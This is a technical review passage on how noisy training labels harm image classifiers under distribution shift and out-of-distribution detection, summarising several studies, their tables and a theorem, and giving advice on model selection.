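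To measure how label noise and image shift interact, the evaluator trains the same network on clean labels and on noisy ones, then tests both versions on ordinary and shifted images with clean labels. Suppose the clean-label version scores 92% on in-distribution (ID) images and 80% on shifted ones, and the noisy-label version scores 90% and 65%. The noise then lowers the score by 2 points on ID images and 15 on shifted ones, an additive interaction of −13 points. H-CAT's test of paired hardness can't measure this interaction because it puts both the blur and the wrong labels in the training set.

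### Reversed rankings on digits and satellite images

Models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy tend to do better on shifted data too. Evaluators often rely on this pattern, called accuracy on the line, but Sanyal and colleagues showed that label noise can reverse it, so that the best model on ID images is among the worst on shifted ones.

In their first experiment, Sanyal and colleagues gave MNIST digits two labels, "below five" and "five or more". They flipped a share of the training labels and coloured each digit so that its colour partly correlated with its label. They then trained small networks of different widths until each one fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The shifted test set had clean labels and a weaker correlation between colour and label. At noise rates of 0% and 15%, networks with higher ID accuracy also did better on the shifted digits. At 20%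 and 25%, networks with higher ID accuracy did worse on them.

Besides memorised labels, reliance on colour may contribute to this reversal. The experiment's description suggests that the colours were assigned using the flipped labels. If ID accuracy is also measured on those labels, colour helps to predict them in a way that the digit's shape can't. A network that relies more on colour would then gain ID accuracy and lose accuracy on the shifted digits, even without memorising any labels. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by assigning the colours before flipping any labels and measuring ID accuracy on clean labels.

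The second experiment used FMoW-CS, a version of the FMoW satellite images in which the region predicts the label. Sanyal and colleagues kept five labels and paired each with a region, such as "place of worship" with Africa. The pairing held for 90% of the training images. They added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and tested on FMoW's later images. At that noise rate, the true label is still the most common one if the errors are spread over the other four. They trained about 400 models, using five network designs with different widths and training settings.

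| Training labels | Region linked to label | Fits every training label | ID accuracy and accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Yes | Rise together |
| Noisy | Yes | Yes | One rises as the other falls |
| Noisy | Yes | No | Rise together, but less closely than with clean labels |
| Noisy | No | Not stated | Almost unrelated |

The models in the third row avoided a complete fit through early stopping, stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps a network simpler) or narrower layers. Their results show that ID accuracy is still a usable guide for such models, but not that early stopping raises accuracy on shifted images.

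Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the reversal required both label noise and a misleading feature, here the region. The table supports this. In the last row, without the link to region, the ranking didn't reverse, but ID accuracy gave almost no information about accuracy on the shifted images, so it would still be a poor basis for choosing a model.

### How memorised labels make a classifier fragile

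To fit a photo of a pear mislabelled "apple", a network has to memorise details of that photo, such as a scratch on the tray. Each memorised error makes the network rely a little more on such details, called nuisance features. In new photos from the same shop, these details vary at random and their effects mostly cancel out. In another shop, many of them may change at once and in the same direction, so their effects may no longer cancel out.

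Theorem 1 in the paper makes this precise for a linear classifier with two classes. The classifier multiplies each feature of an image by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. A few signal features determine the true class, and the shift changes only the nuisance features. Let k be the number of nuisance features with a nonzero weight. The theorem has three conditions:

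- Every nuisance feature in use has a weight of at least τ and at most M, ignoring its sign.
- The shift works against the classifier. On average, counting features with larger weights more, it moves the nuisance features by at least γ in the direction that lowers the score.
- No image starts with a score above τγk, which is the smallest average reduction that the first two conditions allow.

Let C be the highest score of any image before the shift, and let σ limit how much the shift varies around its average for each feature. For any image with a positive score, the probability that the shift makes the score zero or negative is then at least

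1 − e^(−Γ), with Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

In an invented example, τ = 0.1, γ = 0.5, C = 2, σ = 0.5 and M = 0.2. If the classifier uses 50 nuisance features, the shift lowers the score by at least 0.1 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5 on average, which exceeds the highest starting score of 2. Γ is then 0.25, and the lower bound on the error for these images is 22%. With 100 features, the average reduction is at least 5, Γ is 4.5, and the bound is 99%. The bound rises quickly because the average reduction grows in proportion to k, while its random variation grows only with the square root of k.

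The bound is conservative. If the shift is normally distributed, a direct calculation for the same case gives an error of at least 76% with 50 features and 99.9% with 100. With fewer than 40 features, the third condition fails and the theorem gives no bound.

Sanyal and colleagues tested the argument in simulations with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features. With noisy labels, a larger training set raised ID accuracy but lowered accuracy on the shifted data, because the classifier had more wrong labels to memorise and used more nuisance features. With clean labels, more data raised both accuracies.

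### What the linear setting leaves open

The simulated shift is harsher than an ordinary change of shop, which is the same for every classifier. Sanyal and colleagues tailored the shift to each trained classifier by moving every nuisance feature against the sign of the classifier's weight for it. When they turned the shift away from this worst direction, the reversal weakened, and at nearly 90 degrees the usual positive relationship returned. As in Miller and colleagues' simplified problem, a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost always close to 90 degrees from the worst one.

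A real shift therefore lines up with the classifier's weights only if something causes it to, and a misleading feature can do this. If a network has learned to associate Africa with places of worship, a test set without that link goes directly against what it learned. This would explain why the satellite models showed a reversal only when region and label were linked.

The paper also proves less about label noise than the theorem requires. The theorem needs all the nuisance weights in use to be reasonably large, but a further proposition shows only that suitable noise makes at least one of them large, for classifiers that fit all the labels with the smallest possible weights. The simulations suggest that noise raises both the number and the average size of these weights, but the paper doesn't prove this in general.

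The theorem also covers only images with positive scores. A shift that lowers every score makes images of the other class less likely to be misclassified, so with two equally common classes, a 99% error on one class could mean an overall error of about 50%. Nobody knows in advance which features of a deep network are signal and which are nuisance. Sanyal and colleagues leave open which kinds of label noise and training methods make the problem better or worse.

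### Whether more training data helps

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about larger training sets. They also studied linear classifiers that can fit every label, but asked when such a classifier relies on a misleading feature rather than a reliable one.

Their argument comes down to counting how many pictures the classifier has to memorise. Suppose 1,000 training pictures show two kinds of object, and colour matches the true class in 99% of them. With clean labels, a classifier that uses shape has nothing to memorise, while one that uses colour has to memorise the 10 exceptions. If 25% of the labels are wrong, the shape classifier has to memorise 250 pictures and the colour classifier 255. The advantage of shape falls from 10 pictures to 5. In general it is

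n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

pictures, where n is the number of training pictures, γ is here the share in which colour matches the true class, and η is the noise rate. If colour is much easier to learn than shape, an advantage of 5 may be too small to matter. With 10,000 pictures and the same rates it is 50, so more data favours shape. In Qiao and Low's simulation, more data did reduce the error on the exceptions despite the noise.

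The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to, because the papers test different shifts. Qiao and Low change how often colour matches the class but leave the nuisance features alone, so memorising more images does little harm. Sanyal and colleagues change the nuisance features, so every memorised image adds a weakness. Whether more noisy data helps therefore depends on the kind of shift the classifier will meet in use. An evaluator can test this by training on a quarter, a half and all of the data and plotting accuracy on shifted images.

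### Training methods for new domains

Domain generalisation methods train on data from several domains, such as several shops, so that the classifier works in a new one. Two of them, IRM and V-REx, penalise features whose usefulness varies between the training domains. Qiao and Low found that this penalty also discourages memorisation, since an error memorised in one domain doesn't help in another. On coloured MNIST, both methods clearly beat standard training when the labels were noisy, by a margin that grew with the noise rate.

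The advantage mostly disappeared on photographs. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst group. The Waterbirds task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear on water. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men. Mixup trains a model on blends of two pictures and their labels.

| Method | Waterbirds, clean labels | Waterbirds, 10% noise | CelebA, clean labels | CelebA, 10% noise |
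|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7 | 61.4 | 88.1 | 63.1 |
| Mixup | 88.0 | 56.9 | 86.9 | 61.7 |
| Group DRO | 84.9 | 61.9 | 87.6 | 63.0 |
| IRM | 87.0 | 58.8 | 88.0 | 59.3 |
| V-REx | 87.4 | 59.2 | 89.3 | 60.2 |

With 10% noise, IRM and V-REx did slightly worse than standard training. On versions of the two datasets with only two training domains, V-REx beat standard training by 2.0 and 4.5 points, but IRM did worse than standard training on both. On four datasets with entirely new test domains, Mixup did best, with standard training close behind. Qiao and Low find no clear evidence that robustness to label noise leads to better results on real data. They suggest that pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorise less, and that misleading features in photographs may be harder to learn than the colour of a digit.

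The size of the drop matters more than the ranking. Mislabelling 10% of the training images lowered every method's score on the worst group by 23 to 31 points. Small groups are vulnerable because mislabelled images from a large group can outnumber their correctly labelled ones. Suppose 1,000 training images show landbirds on land and 50 show waterbirds on land. With 10% noise, 100 of the landbirds are labelled "waterbird" and only 45 of the waterbirds keep that label, so most of the land images labelled "waterbird" show landbirds.

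### Noise and domain change measured together

*Noise-Aware Generalization* (Wang, Liu and Plummer, 2025) reports accuracy on both familiar and new domains at several label noise rates, so the interaction between noise and domain shift can be calculated. OfficeHome contains everyday objects in several styles, and TerraIncognita contains pictures from wildlife cameras. SAGM and ERM++ are domain generalisation methods. The last column is the multiplicative baseline, which assumes that noise removes the same share of accuracy in the new domain as in the familiar ones. All figures are percentages.

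| Dataset and method | Noise | Familiar domains | New domain | Predicted for new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, SAGM | 0 | 83.4 | 69.1 | |
| | 20 | 76.7 | 64.0 | 63.5 |
| | 40 | 62.0 | 52.0 | 51.4 |
| OfficeHome, ERM++ | 0 | 85.1 | 71.7 | |
| | 20 | 78.5 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| | 40 | 63.1 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| TerraIncognita, SAGM | 0 | 86.7 | 51.3 | |
| | 20 | 78.2 | 40.4 | 46.3 |
| | 40 | 56.4 | 30.9 | 33.4 |
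| TerraIncognita, ERM++ | 0 | 85.9 | 47.5 | |
| | 20 | 75.9 | 45.0 | 42.0 |
| | 40 | 56.1 | 30.6 | 31.0 |

On OfficeHome, the predictions are within a point of the measured accuracies, so the noise did no extra harm in the new domain. On TerraIncognita, the interaction at 20% noise is −5.9 points for SAGM and +3.0 for ERM++, and both are closer to zero at 40%. Because the signs differ and the table has no error bars, there is no consistent evidence of compounding. Combining noise with a new domain evidently doesn't normally cause the reversal seen in FMoW-CS.

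Methods designed for label noise may mistake an unfamiliar domain for noise. UNICON, for example, treats training images with a high loss as probably mislabelled and gives them new labels. On VLCS, which combines four photo collections, the images it accepted as clean came mostly from one collection, while it treated most of another as noise. Adding UNICON to a strong domain generalisation method lowered accuracy on the new domain from 87.7% to 82.8%. When Wang and colleagues made UNICON relabel the same share of every collection, accuracy recovered to 86.8%.

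The paper's own method compares a suspicious image with the average features of each class in the other domains, where a shared background or colour is less likely to mislead, and it reached 88.6%. Anyone testing a method that removes or relabels training images should therefore count how many images it changes in each domain.

### Wrong labels in pre-training

Many developers start from a network pretrained by others and can't inspect the labels it was trained on. *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (2023) shows that an ordinary test can fail to reveal errors in those labels. When 5% or 10% of the pre-training labels were wrong, accuracy on later in-distribution tasks could even improve slightly, but robustness on shifted tasks got steadily worse as the noise increased. The paper links this to the network's features, which spread over more directions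 as the network learns the structure of the noise.

A follow-up, *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2024), reports the same pattern for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The harm on shifted data appeared whether the researchers trained only a linear classifier on the fixed features or made small corrections to the network. A developer choosing between pretrained networks therefore can't judge the quality of their pretraining labels from ID accuracy alone.

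### Detecting new classes after noisy training

Label noise also makes it harder to detect images of new classes. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers. They trained three network designs on 22 sets of labels, with three random seeds, and saved each network at its best validation accuracy and at the end of training. The labels were clean, human or synthetic. The human labels came from CIFAR-10N, CIFAR-100N and Clothing1M, a collection of pictures from shopping websites. For each set of human labels, they made two synthetic sets with the same noise rate, one with uniform errors and one with the same pattern of confusions between classes as the human labels.

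When only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC over all models fell by more than 5 points. The table gives AUROC in per cent for five detectors, each with its best network for that set of labels.

| Detector | Clean labels | 9% human errors | 40% human errors | 40% uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 96.1 | 87.9 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| GRAM | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 88.0 |
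| KNN | 93.6 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 84.1 |
| MSP | 91.3 | 85.2 | 82.5 | 80.1 |
| GradNorm | 86.2 | 79.6 | 84.1 | 72.9 |

These are best-case results, so a developer who can't choose the network based on its results on new classes should expect worse performance. GRAM did well with ResNet-18 but often did worse than chance with the other two designs. Overall, detectors based on distances between features performed best with noisy labels.

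Uniform errors usually harmed detection more than human errors at the same rate, although both gave similar classification accuracy. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues explain that uniform noise makes a network less confident about every image, whereas concentrated errors let it stay confident about some. They recommend uniform noise as a worst case, but MSP's best AUROC on Clothing1M was lower with the human labels (66.0%) than with uniform errors (73.9%).

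### Why detectors confuse mistakes with new classes

MSP has trouble distinguishing new classes from misclassified ID images because both can have a low top probability. Krumpl and colleagues also found that MSP has this problem. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured detection separately for correctly classified and misclassified ID images. For misclassified ID images against new classes, MSP's median AUROC was about 50%, no better than guessing. Only GRAM, ViM and two versions of the Mahalanobis detector had a median of at least 60%.

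For a single new-class dataset, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = a · AUROC_correct + (1 − a) · AUROC_wrong,

where a is ID accuracy, and the two terms compare new-class images with correctly and wrongly classified ID images. Suppose they are 95% and 50%. With an ID accuracy of 95%, the overall AUROC is 92.8%. If label noise lowers ID accuracy to 70%, AUROC falls to 81.5%, although the detector is exactly as good as before on each kind of image. This is also one reason why more accurate classifiers often appear to be better at detection.

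Whether this confusion is a fault depends on what the system does with rejected images. If the scale shows the customer a menu whenever it rejects an image, rejecting an apple that it would have misclassified as a pear is useful. If it reports each rejection to head office as an unknown product, rejecting that apple raises a false alarm.

Early stopping improved almost every detector in the study. The researchers didn't test training methods designed for noisy labels, but suggested doing so next. Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) tested such methods in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* and found that simply combining them with existing detectors wasn't enough. They propose a method that corrects the training loss for label noise and simplifies the network's features, and report that it clearly outperforms existing detectors, especially under heavy noise.

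*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared seven training methods for noisy labels. The table shows results, in per cent, for the six with similar accuracy on CIFAR-100 under 50% uniform label noise.

| Training method | ID accuracy | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 79.3 | 76.1 | 63.9 |
| UNICON | 77.6 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| PSSCL | 77.0 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
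| DivideMix | 75.6 | 76.8 | 60.4 |
| LongReMix | 75.5 | 76.2 | 72.5 |
| RRL | 74.6 | 47.8 | 56.6 |

ProMix is the most accurate, but UNICON's far AUROC is 12 points higher. DivideMix and LongReMix have almost the same accuracy, but their far AUROCs also differ by 12 points. The weighted average can't explain such gaps, because the methods make similar numbers of mistakes. Mao and colleagues found that noisy training can also change where the mistakes fall. For DivideMix, the AUROC for misclassified images against new classes dropped from about 71% with clean labels to about 50% with noisy ones.

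Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. With real label noise, the results were mixed. On Food-101N, a set of food pictures from the web, RRL had both the highest accuracy and the highest AUROC. On CIFAR-10N, five of the six methods have exactly the same AUROC on two sets of labels, although their accuracies differ. This looks more like a copying error than a coincidence, so the CIFAR-10N figures need checking.

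### Choosing a model

If the training labels are noisy and the test images will differ from the training images, ID accuracy alone isn't a safe basis for choosing a model. The risk is greatest when the network has fitted the wrong labels and a shortcut feature, such as region or background, correlates with the label.

A developer can check for memorisation by comparing training accuracy with the estimated share of correct labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a network that has learned the right rule and memorised nothing will match about 80% of the recorded labels. A training accuracy close to 100% means the network has memorised most of the errors. The check is less clear with human labelling errors, because a network can learn some of them as a general pattern.

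The candidates should include an early and a late checkpoint of each network. The evaluator tests each candidate on ID images and on a sample of shifted images from the intended place of use, all with clean labels, and chooses the one with the highest accuracy on the shifted sample among those with acceptable ID accuracy. With 500 shifted images, an accuracy of 70% has a 95% interval of about 4 points either way, which is narrow enough to reveal a serious reversal but not to separate close candidates. The evaluator should report accuracy on a second sample, so that the selection doesn't inflate it. Qiao and Low also chose their models with images from the test domains, so their results assume that a developer has such a sample.

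The evaluator should also plot shifted accuracy against ID accuracy for all candidates, with a separate plot for each important group of images. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a strong positive relationship between the two can be an artefact of pooling different kinds of shifted images.

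A developer who has no shifted images should prefer the earlier checkpoint whenever its ID accuracy is within the margin of error of the later one's. The studies of satellite images and of new-class detection both support this choice, though neither proves that the earlier checkpoint will be more accurate in a new shop.

If the system has to reject new classes, the evaluator also runs several detectors on the chosen checkpoint, including at least one based on feature distances, and reports AUROC separately for correctly and wrongly classified ID images.
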